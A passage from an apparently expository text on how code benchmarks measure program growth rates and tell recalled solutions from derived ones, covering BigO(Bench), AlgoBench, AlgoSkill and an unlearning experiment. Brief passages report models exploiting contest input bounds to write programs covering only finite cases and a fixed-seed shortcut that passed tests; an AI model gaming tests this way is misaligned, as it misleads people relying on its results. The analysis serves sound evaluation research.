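A low ENAMEL score doesn't show whether the algorithm or its implementation was at fault. Calling a program asymptotically better requires knowing its growth rate, and no general procedure can determine the growth rate of every program. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 theorem that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. For any program P that needs no input, we can write a program Q that runs P for n steps, where n is the size of Q's own input. Q then stops if P is still running, and otherwise runs for another n² steps. If P never finishes, Q takes linear time. If P finishes after a billion steps, Q takes quadratic time on every input of a billion items or more. A procedure that could always tell these growth rates apart would reveal whether P ever finishes, so it can't exist.

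The theorem still allows people to prove the growth rates of particular programs one at a time, as textbooks do. But proofs take expertise, and Chambon and colleagues, who labelled more than a million programs for BigO(Bench), could not find enough qualified annotators. Benchmarks therefore estimate growth rates instead. Estimates based on timing can be wrong. For example, anyone who timed Q only on inputs below a billion would call it linear.

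### Time limits and completion curves

The simplest way to estimate a program's growth rate is to run it under a time limit, as contests and ENAMEL's levels do. Time limits easily separate a quadratic program from an n log n one, but programs between the two are harder to judge. With n up to 300,000 and a limit of one second, a program that takes n√n steps would need 1.6 × 10⁸, close to the most a contest server can run in that time, so whether it passes would depend on the implementation and the machine. Chambon and colleagues add that limits can be badly set for a particular language, and that loose ones let quadratic programs through.

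Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *OIBench* that a single threshold separates growth rates only coarsely and that the choice of threshold affects the scores. Their benchmark has 250 olympiad-level problems that coaches of Chinese contest teams had kept unpublished, each with the coach's own solution as the reference. Instead of using one threshold, they plot a completion curve, which shows the share of test cases that a model's programs solve within each time limit. The limits are percentages of the reference solution's time, plotted on a logarithmic scale. A second curve does the same for memory.

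Zhu and colleagues drew the curves for models from 2024 and 2025. Every model's curve was still rising after 100 per cent of the reference solution's time, so some correct outputs took longer to produce than the reference solution needed. OpenAI's o4-mini did best overall, but below 10 per cent of the reference time it fell behind GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which do not reason at length before answering. Zhu and colleagues suggest that these two models know many naive algorithms, which do well on simple tests. They also drew a curve for university contestants on 44 of the problems, and the best reasoning models were more efficient than most of the contestants.

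The curves measure speed better than they measure growth rates. If every program from a model took twice as long, the model's curve would keep its shape and move to the right, because a factor of two is the same distance everywhere on a logarithmic scale. A worse growth rate would stretch the curve, since small tests would pass early and large ones late or never. But each curve pools the tests of all the problems, and a wrong answer lowers it just as a timeout does. Slow implementations of the right algorithms would also produce the rise beyond 100 per cent, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as a sign of worse algorithms.

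### Fitting a curve to running times

BigO(Bench) estimates the growth rate directly. Given a Python program and one example input, its framework enlarges the input by several methods, some of them random, up to 3,000 times its original size. It runs the program on each version in isolation and records time and memory. For each function in a fixed list, such as n, n log n and n², it then finds the multiple that comes closest to the measurements. It labels the program with the function that has the smallest error, after an adjustment that favours simpler functions. If the program has several arguments, the framework enlarges each alone and then some together, to distinguish n + m from n × m.

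A program's measured growth rate depends on how "size" is defined and which inputs are tested. A program that visits every node and connection of a network takes O(n + m) steps for n nodes and m connections. Its growth looks linear in n if the test networks have about as many connections as nodes, and quadratic if nearly every pair of nodes is connected.

Chambon and colleagues applied the framework to solutions from Code Contests, a public collection of problems mostly from the contest site Codeforces. They labelled 1,190,250 programs for 3,105 problems. On a sample of 125, the time labels matched a human's analysis 84 per cent of the time, but the sample is small enough that the true rate could be anywhere from about 78 to 90 per cent. They also ran the framework three times on the same 12,800 model-written programs, and any two runs agreed on about 97 per cent of them. One of the most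 common disagreements was between O(n) and O(n log n).

An error rate of 16 per cent is serious when judging a single program, but it matters much less when comparing models. Deliberately corrupting about 15 per cent of the time labels at random lowered all the models' prediction scores by nearly the same proportion, about 14 per cent, and did not change their ranking.

The framework can only choose from its list of candidate growth rates. A program whose true rate isn't on the list gets the nearest one that is, so the framework would presumably label the new 3SUM algorithm, with its exponent of 1.9992, as quadratic. A longer list would hardly help, because some differences are too small to measure and can only be established by proof. For example, one standard method for tracking which items belong to the same group takes m·α(n) steps for m operations, where α grows without limit but stays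 below 4 for any input a computer could hold. Chambon and colleagues point out that no fitted curve can distinguish this from m.

Once they had the labels, the researchers gave models a problem and a growth rate that some human solution had achieved, and asked for a correct program with that growth rate. They told the models to assume that inputs could grow without limit, because without this instruction some models had noticed the contest's input bounds and written programs that only had to cover a finite set of cases. Four of the fourteen models show the pattern.

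| Model | Correct program, no growth rate requested | Correct, with the requested growth rate | Correct, with the fastest growth rate on record | Correct for every growth rate on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron-Ultra | 80.0% | 33.5% | 51.8% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B | 70.1% | 29.2% | 46.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 70.0% | 29.1% | 43.5% | 6.5% |
| GPT-4o | 51.0% | 20.6% | 30.2% | 4.3% |

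Models did better when asked for the fastest growth rate than for slower ones, the opposite of what one would expect from human programmers. Adding a pointless sort is an easy way to turn a linear program into an n log n one, but the models seldom did this. Chambon and colleagues suspect that the models had memorized the popular fast solutions, which is plausible because the problems and their solutions are public and older than the models. The last column therefore tests control over growth rates, and a model could know many fast algorithms and still score low on it. The fourth column is more relevant to finding fast algorithms, but it compares models with the best solution a contestant had already submitted.

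Fitting also gives the constant that multiplies the chosen function, which makes it possible to compare the constant factors of programs with the same growth rate. On problems that six stronger models had all solved, Qwen3 32B's best program out of 20 attempts had a lower constant than about 80 per cent of the human solutions with the same growth rate.

### Reading the code

A program's text covers every input, so it contains information that timing can miss. An analyser can parse the text into a syntax tree, a structured outline of its loops, branches and function calls, and count how deeply the loops over the input are nested. Two nested loops over n items suggest n² steps, and a function that calls itself on each half of its input suggests a logarithmic recursion depth. This works for most simple programs but fails when the running time depends on something other than nesting. Chambon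 and colleagues cite SPEED, a 2009 analyser that did not run the program and found precise bounds for only somewhat more than half of the loops its makers had met in practice.

Counting nested loops can overestimate a program's growth rate. The Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm from the previous section has a loop inside a loop, so this method gives n², but the algorithm runs in linear time because the total number of fallbacks is capped.

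A Python program's growth rate can differ from what its code suggests. A loop that builds a string by appending one letter at a time seems to copy the whole string at each step, which would make it quadratic. The standard Python interpreter usually extends the string in place, so the loop is linear. If an added line keeps a second reference to the string, the interpreter can no longer do this and the loop becomes quadratic, although that line copies nothing itself. Removing the first item of a list looks like one step but shifts all the remaining items, so a search through a network that uses a list as its queue can take quadratic time even though its structure suggests linear time.

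### A language model as judge

A language model can also estimate a program's growth rate from its code, without being restricted to fixed rules about loops. BigO(Bench) tests this. The best model, DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B, matched the measured label 64.2 per cent of the time, compared with 39.5 per cent for answering O(n) to every question. Long reasoning helped little, since Google's Gemma 3 27B reached 60.8 per cent without it. Training Llama 3.1 70B on 20,000 labelled solutions only raised the share of problems for which it got every label right from 33.8 to 36.5 per cent.

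Some of the disagreements must come from the labels, about one in six of which is wrong, and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so today's would probably do better. But a model that gives the usual answer for a familiar-looking program will fail on programs that need an unusual argument. Qiu and colleagues mention the splay tree, a search structure that rearranges itself each time a program uses it. A single operation seems to take O(n) time, and its inventors needed a sophisticated analysis to show that the average time per operation over a sequence is O(log n).

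A curve fitted to measured running times can suggest the wrong growth rate. The Agrawal–Kayal–Saxena test, which decides whether a number n is prime, has a running time of roughly (log n)¹², a polynomial in the number of digits, but for practical inputs its curve looks exponential. Ignoring constants, (log n)¹² is larger than n until n has about 23 decimal digits, so for smaller numbers the formula predicts a longer running time than trying every possible divisor.

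### AlgoBench's three-layer verifier

Combining the methods should help if each fails in its own way. *ALGOBENCH* combines them on contest problems that Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) altered so that the original solution no longer works. Every problem has a target growth rate, a list of growth rates that are too slow, and tags for expected or forbidden algorithms. For example, a problem with Q operations on a list of N numbers may have a target of O((N + Q) log N) and an expected tag of lazy segment tree, which stores results for ever smaller stretches of the list and postpones updates until a query needs them.

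The first layer is structural analysis. It parses the program and estimates time and memory from its loops, recursion and the sizes of its tables. The second checks the code for signs of the expected algorithm and for signs of the forbidden one. A language model may suggest a tag, but only evidence in the code counts. The third layer times the program on inputs of increasing size, from 1,000 to 32,000 in the published protocol, takes the median of five runs at each size, and fits the formula

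T(n) = c · n^a · (log n)^g

It rejects the program if the fitted exponent a exceeds the target by more than 0.15. A program gets credit for optimal time only if it is correct and passes all three layers. If the evidence is incomplete, the verdict is "uncertain" and the program gets no credit.

Song and colleagues tested the verifier on 280 programs whose status they knew: 80 optimal reference solutions, 80 solutions to the original problems, which were now too slow or wrong, 60 brute-force programs and 60 programs written by models.

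| Layers used | Agreed with the known label | Wrongly called optimal | Wrongly called suboptimal | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing only | 74.5% | 9.2% | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| Structure only | 86.9% | 5.8% | 3.2% | 4.1% |
| Structure and tags | 89.2% | 3.4% | 2.8% | 5.1% |
| All three | 91.8% | 2.1% | 3.6% | 6.4% |

Timing was the least reliable layer by itself, but adding it to structure and tags reduced the share of programs wrongly called optimal from 3.4 to 2.1 per cent. The gain in overall agreement is less certain, because the figures for all three layers add up to 103.9 per cent, while those for timing alone and for structure alone each add up to 100. If the last three columns are right, agreement was 87.9 per cent, slightly below the figure for structure and tags.

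The tolerance of 0.15 has a predictable cost. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the running time n^a is a straight line with slope a. The slope of n log n changes with n, and calculus gives it as

1 + 1/ln n

where ln is the natural logarithm. This local exponent is about 1.14 at n = 1,000, 1.11 at 10,000 and 1.07 at a million. Throughout the range that the verifier tests, an n log n program is therefore within 0.15 of a linear one. If the target is O(n), the program passes, although it has a higher growth rate. By the same arithmetic, n² log n passes for n².

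The term (log n)^g in the formula does not help, because the rule uses only a. A perfect fit to an n log n program gives a = 1 and g = 1, but the rule would also pass a program that takes n (log n)² steps. With real timings, the fit can hardly separate the two parameters, because log n grows by a factor of only 1.5 between 1,000 and 32,000 items. At the six sizes in the protocol, a suitable multiple of n^1.117 stays within about 1.2 per cent of n log n, so a little noise in the timings can raise a and lower g, or the reverse. Larger inputs would help only slowly, because the slope of n log n approaches 1 as they grow.

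A stricter tolerance would start to reject good programs because of noise, so timing programs at these sizes will miss some logarithmic factors. This matters because replacing an n log n method with a linear one is an asymptotic improvement. On a million items it removes a factor of about 20, ignoring constant factors. The third layer can't confirm such an improvement, so the judgment depends on the structural analysis and the tags.

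The tag check has a more serious flaw: it can refuse credit to a correct program with the right growth rate because the program doesn't use the expected algorithm. The rule for a lazy segment tree looks for recursive functions that pass postponed updates down before they descend. Contestants also write segment trees with loops that work up from the bottom, which have the same growth rate but no recursion for the rule to find. The rule would also miss a program built on a different data structure, or on an idea the problem's authors had not thought of. The validation barely tests this risk, since its 80 optimal programs were the authors' own reference solutions, which naturally use the expected algorithms. The check can therefore penalize the kind of program that a search for new algorithms is meant to find.

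The tags do help detect wrong algorithms that the other methods miss. In one AlgoBench problem, the task is to choose items of the greatest total value within a weight limit. Models repeatedly submitted a program that took the items with the highest ratio of value to weight first. This rule is fast but wrong, because the items it takes first can leave no room for a more valuable combination. Every sampled program passed the functional tests but got no credit for optimal time, because the problem requires dynamic programming.

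### Inputs that provoke the worst case

The result of any method that runs the program also depends on the inputs tested. Growth rates describe the worst case, but a timing covers only those inputs, so the label from a fitted curve is at best a lower bound on the worst-case growth rate. With random inputs, it can be far too low. Naive substring search, the earlier example, makes an average of 1.04 comparisons per position on random text with 26 equally likely letters. It makes about 104,000 comparisons on a text of 100,000 letters and twice as many on a text twice as long, so any fitted curve would be linear.

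If the text is 100,000 a's and the phrase is 49,999 a's followed by a b, the naive search makes about 2.5 billion character comparisons, and doubling both lengths quadruples that number. Random tests rarely produce such cases, so a benchmark with only random tests would measure the same growth rate for the naive search as for the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, and a model would get no credit for writing the better algorithm.

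The same thing happens with less obvious programs. Chambon and colleagues note that quicksort takes Θ(n log n) time on randomly ordered lists and Θ(n²) on nearly sorted ones. Python's sets normally find an item in constant time, but adding n numbers chosen to map to the same places in memory takes quadratic time. A random generator will almost never produce such numbers. Contestants guard against this trick by scrambling their numbers with a random constant.

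Qiu and colleagues found that two earlier efficiency benchmarks, EffiBench and Mercury, used test generators written by GPT models, and that the tests were mostly random. For ENAMEL, ChatGPT wrote an initial test generator for each problem. A human expert then worked out whether the problem had unusual cases that would expose wrong programs, or non-random worst cases that would expose slow ones, and added them by hand. Finding the worst cases requires knowing the slow algorithms as well as the fast one, because an input that is hard for one slow program may be easy for another.

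They tested the value of this work with two flawed programs for HumanEval problem 31, which asks whether a number n is prime. The naive program tries divisors one by one, which is correct but takes O(n) time. The other uses the Fermat test, which rests on a theorem that if n is prime and a is not a multiple of n, then aⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by n. For n = 13 and a = 2, the power is 4,096, or 315 × 13 + 1, so the remainder is 1. For n = 15 and a = 2, the remainder is 4, so 15 can't be prime. The test is very fast because repeated squaring finds the remainder in about log n multiplications. But some composite numbers also pass. For example, 561 is 3 × 11 × 17, yet it passes for every a that shares no factor with it.

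| Test generator | Naive program (correct, slow) | Fermat test (fast, wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.91 | 1.25 |
| Expert | 0.17 | 0.00 |

The scores are on ENAMEL's scale, where 1 is the speed of the expert's reference solution. With random tests, the naive program seemed almost as good as the expert's, and the wrong program seemed better than either. Numbers like 561, called Carmichael numbers, are rare. There are only 43 below a million, so a random generator is very unlikely to pick one. The naive program probably did well because most numbers have a small divisor. About 88 per cent of whole numbers have one below 100, and a program that stops at the first divisor finishes those almost at once. It runs for long only on primes and on numbers whose divisors are all large.

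## Telling recall from derivation

A finished program doesn't show how the model arrived at it. The digit-by-digit program for counting sevens could look the same whether the model had memorized it, recognized a familiar type of problem or worked out the grouping by remainder.

Recall means reproducing a solution that the training data already linked to the problem. Adaptation means applying or modifying a known method to solve a problem whose solution the model has not seen. Derivation means arriving at a method that the training data did not contain. These categories overlap, since contest training consists largely of learning to adapt, and even celebrated inventors started from methods they knew. The distinction still matters in practice, because a model that can only recall is of little use to someone with a problem of their own, however well it does on benchmarks.

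### Evidence of contamination

There is now evidence of contamination on HumanEval, the source of ENAMEL's problems. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a test in which base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, saw a few examples from a benchmark and continued the text. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96 per cent of the HumanEval problems with their reference implementations, none of which were in its input. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base wrote out 9 per cent.

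Those implementations are HumanEval's own canonical solutions, so a model that has memorized them can solve nearly every problem correctly, but its solutions to the harder ones will be inefficient. Contamination may therefore be one reason why newer models, when asked directly, wrote more correct programs than GPT-4o mini but no more efficient ones. Memorizing ENAMEL's expert solutions, which are also public, would instead make a model's programs more efficient.

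Comparing a model's scores on older and newer problems is a rougher check. A model can't have memorized a problem that appeared after its training data was collected, so a sharp drop on newer problems suggests that it recalled the older ones. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) recounts that Narayanan and Kapoor found GPT-4 regularly solved easy Codeforces problems from before 5 September 2021 but none of those added after that date. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) reports a milder drop for later models, measured with the ratings that contest sites use to rank people. OpenAI's o4-mini fell from a peak above 2300 to about 1900 on more recent contests, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost nearly 600 points within a few rounds, far more than human contestants usually lose. Changes in the style of contests may account for part of these drops.

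The newest date check is in *InteractBench* (2026), which covers interactive contest problems, where a program has to make queries to get hidden information. For six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, the pass rate changed gradually with the problems' year of release, with no sudden drop. However, the method would tend to hide a sudden drop, because each point on the curve averages all the problems from a given year onwards. If every year had equally many problems, and a model solved 60 per cent of them in each of the first three years and 20 per cent in each of the next two, the curve would fall more gradually, with values of 44, 40, 33, 20 and 20 per cent.

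Contamination probably matters most where a good method is hard to find. *BenchChecker* (2026) tested this on bug fixing by removing the contaminated cases from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The success rate of the ten best submissions fell by less than 10 per cent on bugs that take a person up to an hour to fix, but by more than 20 per cent on those that take one to four hours.

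Failure on a test whose problems a model may have seen in training is easier to interpret than success, because a model that fails a problem has neither recalled the solution nor derived it. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) evaluated GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on contest problems older than either model, and describes the result as a measure of "combined retrieval and reasoning capabilities". Both models did much worse on hard dynamic programming and greedy problems.

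### Changing a problem until its solution fails

Song and colleagues built AlgoBench so that a recalled published solution gives a wrong answer or times out. They took 300 fairly hard problems from four contest sites and changed them with ten kinds of transformation. Some raise the input limit until an algorithm with the old growth rate is too slow. Others change what the program should optimize, or add a condition that makes a greedy rule fail.

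One transformation makes a problem's fixed data changeable. In the original problem, a program receives a list of up to 100,000 integers and must answer up to 100,000 queries, each asking for the sum of a stretch of the list. The standard solution uses prefix sums, the running totals at each position. For the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, the running totals begin 3, 4, 8, 9. The sum of positions 2 to 4 is the total at position 4 minus the total at position 1, or 9 − 3 = 6. After one pass through the list, each query takes a single subtraction, so the task takes O(n + Q) time for n numbers and Q queries.

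In the altered problem, both limits are 200,000, and each operation either adds a number x to every element in a stretch or asks for the largest element in a stretch. Prefix sums don't work here because one update can change nearly all the running totals, and subtracting one total from another doesn't give the maximum. Going through the stretch element by element for each operation could take 4 × 10¹⁰ steps.

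The new reference solution uses a lazy segment tree, which stores the maximum of the whole list, of each half, of each quarter and so on down to single elements. For the eight numbers above, the pairs have maxima 3, 4, 9 and 6. To add 10 to positions 3 to 6, the program changes only the two middle pairs, to 14 and 19, and notes on each that its elements still need the 10. It then updates the maxima of the larger stretches that contain them. If a later query asks for position 4 alone, the program passes the note down one level and finds 1 + 10 = 11. Each operation visits at most four stretches per level, and a list of 200,000 has about 19 levels, so the whole task needs at most about 15 million visits.

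A language model drafted the altered statements, and Song and colleagues accepted a candidate only if it passed four gates.

| Gate | Condition | Candidates left of 1,212 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original solution gives a wrong answer or exceeds the time or memory limit | 865 |
| 2 | A new reference solution agrees with a brute-force program on at least 1,000 small random inputs | 726 |
| 3 | The statement is not a near-paraphrase, and the algorithm type or the growth rate has changed | 639 |
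| 4 | The verifier confirms the growth rate of the new reference solution in time and memory | 598 |

The first gate removes the most candidates. Without it, the original solution would have solved 38.7 per cent of the accepted problems, and without the second gate, 16.8 per cent of them would have had a faulty reference solution.

Besides pass@1, Song and colleagues report the share of problems for which a model writes a correct program with the optimal growth rate. They also report a trap rate, the share of wrong programs that reuse the original problem's algorithm. A model that recalls algorithms instead of deriving them should have a high trap rate.

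| Model | Original problems, pass@1 | Altered problems, pass@1 | Altered problems, pass@5 | Correct and time-optimal, altered problems | Trap rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 92.3% | 44.3% | 81.8% | 63.6% | 18.2% |
| GPT-4o | 76.9% | 50.0% | 72.7% | 63.6% | 19.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.5% | 55.8% | 81.8% | 59.1% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% | 45.0% | 63.6% | 54.5% | 3.6% |
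| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.0% | 72.7% | 72.7% | 54.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.3% | 55.8% | 66.7% | 54.1% | 19.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86.5% | 56.5% | 80.0% | 60.9% | 12.8% |

Average pass@1 for the first five models fell from 85.1 to 53.6 per cent. It fell by 33.3 points for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the newest in the study, so they were no more robust. The rate of time-optimal solutions fell less, by about 20 points for the older models and 24 for the newer ones. This rate can exceed pass@1, apparently because it counts a problem as solved if any of five attempts qualifies.

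### What the drop measures

Memory does not explain the whole drop, because the altered problems are also harder. They have larger limits and often need a more advanced algorithm, and Song and colleagues did not test how much worse human contestants do on them. Their breakdown by year suggests a rough division between memory and difficulty. GPT-4o solved 82.4 per cent of the original problems from 2020 and 44.2 per cent of the altered versions, a gap of 38.2 points. For 2024 the scores were 63.8 and 40.7 per cent, a gap of 23.1 points. Although Song and colleagues treat the gap as a measure of memorization, the model had little chance to memorize the 2024 problems, so the gap for that year presumably comes mostly from difficulty. That leaves about 15 points of the 2020 gap to memory.

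The sample is also small. The benchmark's primary set has 420 altered problems, but the scores for the two newest models come from only 52. A score of 55.8 per cent on 52 problems is compatible with a true rate between about 42 and 69 per cent. The drop is too large to be chance, but 52 problems are too few to show which of the two models adapts better, or whether they are better than the older ones. For the older models, Song and colleagues fully verified only 11 problems, so each problem is worth 9 points. The average drop on those 11 was 16.0 points, half the headline figure, and GPT-4o's score did not drop at all.

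The knapsack problem from the previous section, where a wrong greedy program passed every functional test, is one of those 11. A model could gain 9 points in pass rate from this problem alone without writing a correct program. The first gate should have prevented this, since it admits a problem only if the old solution fails. Apparently the tests used to score the models were weaker than those used to admit the problem. The pass rates on altered problems are therefore more likely too high than too low.

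The kinds of failure are better evidence of recall than the size of the drop. Song and colleagues sorted 400 of GPT-4o's failed programs by hand. In 42.3 per cent of them, the model had implemented the original problem's algorithm. In another 21.8 per cent, it had a relevant idea but missed the step that would have made the program fast enough. Only 9.0 per cent were ordinary bugs. The automatic check gave a trap rate of 19.7 per cent for the same model, so it may miss many cases.

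Models also handled some changes of algorithm much better than others. Going from brute force to a lazy segment tree was relatively easy. The pass rate was 28.4 per cent when a greedy rule had to give way to dynamic programming, and 22.6 per cent when a fixed network became one that loses connections over time. A lazy segment tree is a standard tool that contestants learn for this combination of updates and maxima, so a model that switches to it has adapted to the changed problem by choosing another known method. AlgoBench can't show derivation, because all its reference algorithms are established.

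In another experiment, Song and colleagues raised the input limit N of some problems in six steps from 2,000 to 200,000. The pass rate fell most between 10,000 and 50,000, where quadratic programs stop being fast enough, since an input five times as large means 25 times the work. The models were given the limit and could have calculated the growth rate they needed, as a contestant would. The trap rate also rose with N, which Song and colleagues interpret as models falling back on the familiar solution when the constraints get harder. A simpler explanation is that the rate would rise even if the models wrote the same program every time, because it counts only wrong programs, and a quadratic program that is fast enough at 10,000 is too slow, and therefore wrong, at 50,000.

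The same caution applies to the retrieval experiment, in which the models saw the original problem and its solution before the altered one, with a warning not to copy. Gemini 2.5 Flash's trap rate rose from 3.6 to 30.0 per cent, and GPT-5.4's from 19.2 to 27.5 per cent. But both models also solved more problems. GPT-5.4's pass@1 rose from 55.8 to 70.7 per cent, so it wrote fewer wrong programs, and the share of all its programs that reused the old algorithm stayed at about 8 per cent. The example seems to have reduced GPT-5.4's other mistakes but not this one. Gemini's share did increase, from about 2 to 11 per cent of all its programs, although this is based on very few problems. The trap rate fell for three of the older models, including Claude Haiku 4.5.

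The main results come from a prompt that told the models to output "only the code, no explanation". Another prompt asked them to identify the decisive constraint, then the growth rate it requires, and then an algorithm. The second prompt raised GPT-5.4 to 69.9 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 to 74.1 per cent, so for the newest models much of the drop comes from answering immediately. This fits the ENAMEL results, where newer models wrote much faster programs when they planned first.

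### New problems for known algorithms

Another way to prevent recall is to write problems that have never been public. *AlgBench* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark with a similar name, contains more than 3,000 such problems written by experienced competitors. Each problem requires exactly one of 27 algorithms. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale correctly answered 92 per cent of the problems that required plain search or recursion, about 70 per cent of those that required a greedy algorithm, and 49 per cent of those that required dynamic programming or something similar.

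The high score on the simple methods shows that models can do more than repeat whole solutions. The low score on dynamic programming is harder to explain. Sun and colleagues blame training on pairs of problems and solutions, because a finished solution doesn't show why its table has the entries it has. That is plausible, and Mixtral got the choice of entries wrong on the count of sevens. But dynamic programming is also hard for people, and the benchmark grades answers rather than growth rates.

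*AlgoSkill* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026), by the team behind AlgoBench, includes a test of growth rates. It presents a method for getting models to design algorithms step by step, using a library of twenty "skills", such as reading the constraints, writing a brute-force version, or replacing a repeated scan with a data structure. A trained scheduler proposes the next skill, and a search procedure explores different sequences, guided by compilation, tests and estimates of the growth rate.

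To rule out memorized solutions, Song and colleagues generated 200 problems by varying the sizes and constraints of ten algorithm families, such as finding the shortest route through a grid or the largest value in a sliding window. They treat one growth rate as optimal for each family. They checked each program's output against a reference solution, and a language model then read the correct programs and judged whether their growth rates were optimal. The figures below are for Claude Haiku, the smallest of Anthropic's models.

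| Method | Correct programs, of 200 | Time-optimal, share of correct | Correct and time-optimal, share of all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 151 | 45% | 34% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 147 | 68% | 50% |
| AlgoSkill | 155 | 89% | 69% |

The methods differ very little in correctness, so nearly all of the gain comes from the choice of algorithm. Plain step-by-step reasoning, without a skill library, produces almost half of that gain.

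The 45 per cent for direct requests is about half the rate the same paper reports on 275 public contest problems, where 91.4 per cent of a Claude Haiku model's correct programs were time-optimal with a direct request. Memorized solutions may explain part of the difference. The tests may also contribute, because the large inputs in contest problems make most slow programs fail, whereas the generated benchmark counts a slow program as correct if its output is right.

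Varying the sizes produces new problems that the same algorithms solve. All ten families are standard course material, so the test shows whether a model picks the right textbook algorithm. One of the targets is not optimal. For finding the K most frequent values among N, the listed target is O(N log K), using a heap (a structure that gives quick access to its smallest item). A program can instead count the values with a hash table, sort them into N bins by frequency, and read the bins from the highest frequency down, which takes O(N) time on average. A judge that compares programs with the listed target might reject this faster one.

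The judge is a weak point, because language models often got growth rates wrong in BigO(Bench), though familiar algorithms like these should be easier to judge. With AlgoSkill, all 140 correct programs from the small model Llama 3.1 8B were judged optimal, compared with 63 per cent for direct requests. That seems too good for a model of its size. The same researchers devised the method and built the test, and several of the paper's other tables list only the models that AlgoSkill improved. The safest conclusion is that prompting for constraints and growth rates makes models choose better among algorithms they know, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

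### Making a model forget an algorithm

Every model has read about the famous algorithms many times, so new problems can't test whether it could have discovered one. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model forget one algorithm and then gave it a problem that calls for it. Training a new model on data that never mention the algorithm would be a cleaner experiment, but it is too expensive.

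For Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest routes, Zhao and colleagues first trained the model on about 3,000 questions about the algorithm, paired with answers that claimed not to know it. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model answered a few dozen questions about the algorithm and shortest routes, and a second model gave a reward of 1 to each readable answer that revealed nothing about the algorithm and 0 to any other. To stop the model from learning only to open with a refusal, they began its answers for it with words to the effect that it remembered. Alongside this, they kept training the model on ordinary mathematics and programming questions to preserve its other abilities.

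The strongest of their three models was Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small open model from Alibaba. After this treatment, 99.8 per cent of its test answers, averaged over ten algorithms, showed no knowledge of the target algorithm. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a general programming test, fell from 55.2 to 50.3 per cent.

The model then received a programming problem with a request to invent a new method. The prompt also stated the growth rate to reach, which is a considerable hint, since nobody told the original inventors what was possible. If a program failed, the same forgetful model read it as a critic and explained the failure without giving the solution, and then the model tried again. Each algorithm had 128 trials with no further hint, 128 with a hint about the general approach, and 128 with a step-by-step description.

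Dijkstra's algorithm keeps a provisional distance from the start for every node of a network. At each step, it takes the unfinished node with the smallest provisional distance, makes that distance final, and checks whether going through this node shortens the way to its neighbours. If no connection has a negative length, the final distance is correct, because a detour through a node further away can't be shorter. Scanning all N nodes at each of N steps takes O(N²) time.

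In one successful trial without hints, the model first considered two shortest-route methods that it still remembered, Floyd–Warshall and Bellman–Ford. Both take O(N³) time if nearly every pair of nodes is directly connected, and a Bellman–Ford program timed out in the third round. In the fourth round, the model proposed scanning all unprocessed nodes after each step to choose the next one, and this program passed. In a failed trial, it was still submitting Bellman–Ford in the twentieth round and had begun to suspect that the time requirement was wrong.

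| Algorithm | Task | Original model, no hint | After forgetting, no hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray code | Order bit strings so that neighbours differ in one bit | 98.4% | 70.3% | 60.9% | 100.0% |
| Euclid | Greatest common divisor | 100.0% | 64.8% | 97.7% | 100.0% |
| Floyd–Warshall | Shortest routes between all pairs of nodes | 74.2% | 44.5% | 80.5% | 100.0% |
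| Dijkstra | Shortest routes from one node | 100.0% | 22.7% | 83.6% | 98.4% |
| Bellman–Ford | The same, with negative lengths allowed | 86.7% | 15.6% | 64.8% | 92.2% |
| Boyer–Moore vote | Find the majority value with constant memory | 96.1% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 100.0% |
| Prim | Cheapest network that connects all nodes | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Manacher | Longest palindrome in a text | 94.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
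| Knuth–Morris–Pratt | Find a phrase in a text | 100.0% | 0.0% | 10.2% | 18.0% |
| Strassen | Multiply matrices faster than n³ | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The original model's column comes from a later revision of the study, which extended the list to twenty algorithms and changed some of the hints, so small differences from the other columns mean little.

Without hints, the model recovered five of the ten algorithms at least once. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models can reinvent algorithms they can reach by incremental search, but not those that need a counterintuitive leap. Removing the critic lowered the average success rate from 21.8 to 9.5 per cent, but the model still recovered the same five algorithms. Replacing it with the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2, which still knew the algorithms, raised the average to 34.8 per cent but added only Prim's algorithm, which the model recovered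 in 1.6 per cent of trials.

Zhao and colleagues counted a recovery only if the program passed the tests and then their own inspection. In the later revision, one model solved the majority problem by checking 64 positions from a number generator with a fixed starting value. With truly random positions, the chance that all 64 miss the majority value is below 2⁻⁶⁴. With a fixed starting value, the positions depend only on the length of the list, so anyone who knows the program can make it fail by putting other values there. Zhao and colleagues rejected the program, though its idea differs from the textbook one and is close to a sound algorithm.

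### How much the model forgot

The failures in the table are weak evidence that the model cannot reinvent an algorithm. Strassen's algorithm multiplies two matrices by splitting each into quarters and combining seven products of smaller matrices instead of the obvious eight. The original model also failed at this task in every trial without hints, so its failure after forgetting is no evidence about reinvention. Even the step-by-step hint, which spells out all seven products, did not help, so the obstacle was presumably writing a program that was fast enough. Further reinforcement learning on the task itself, with running time as the reward, produced a working program for five of the task's eight versions. The model had the formulas in front of it, so it was implementing the algorithm, not deriving it.

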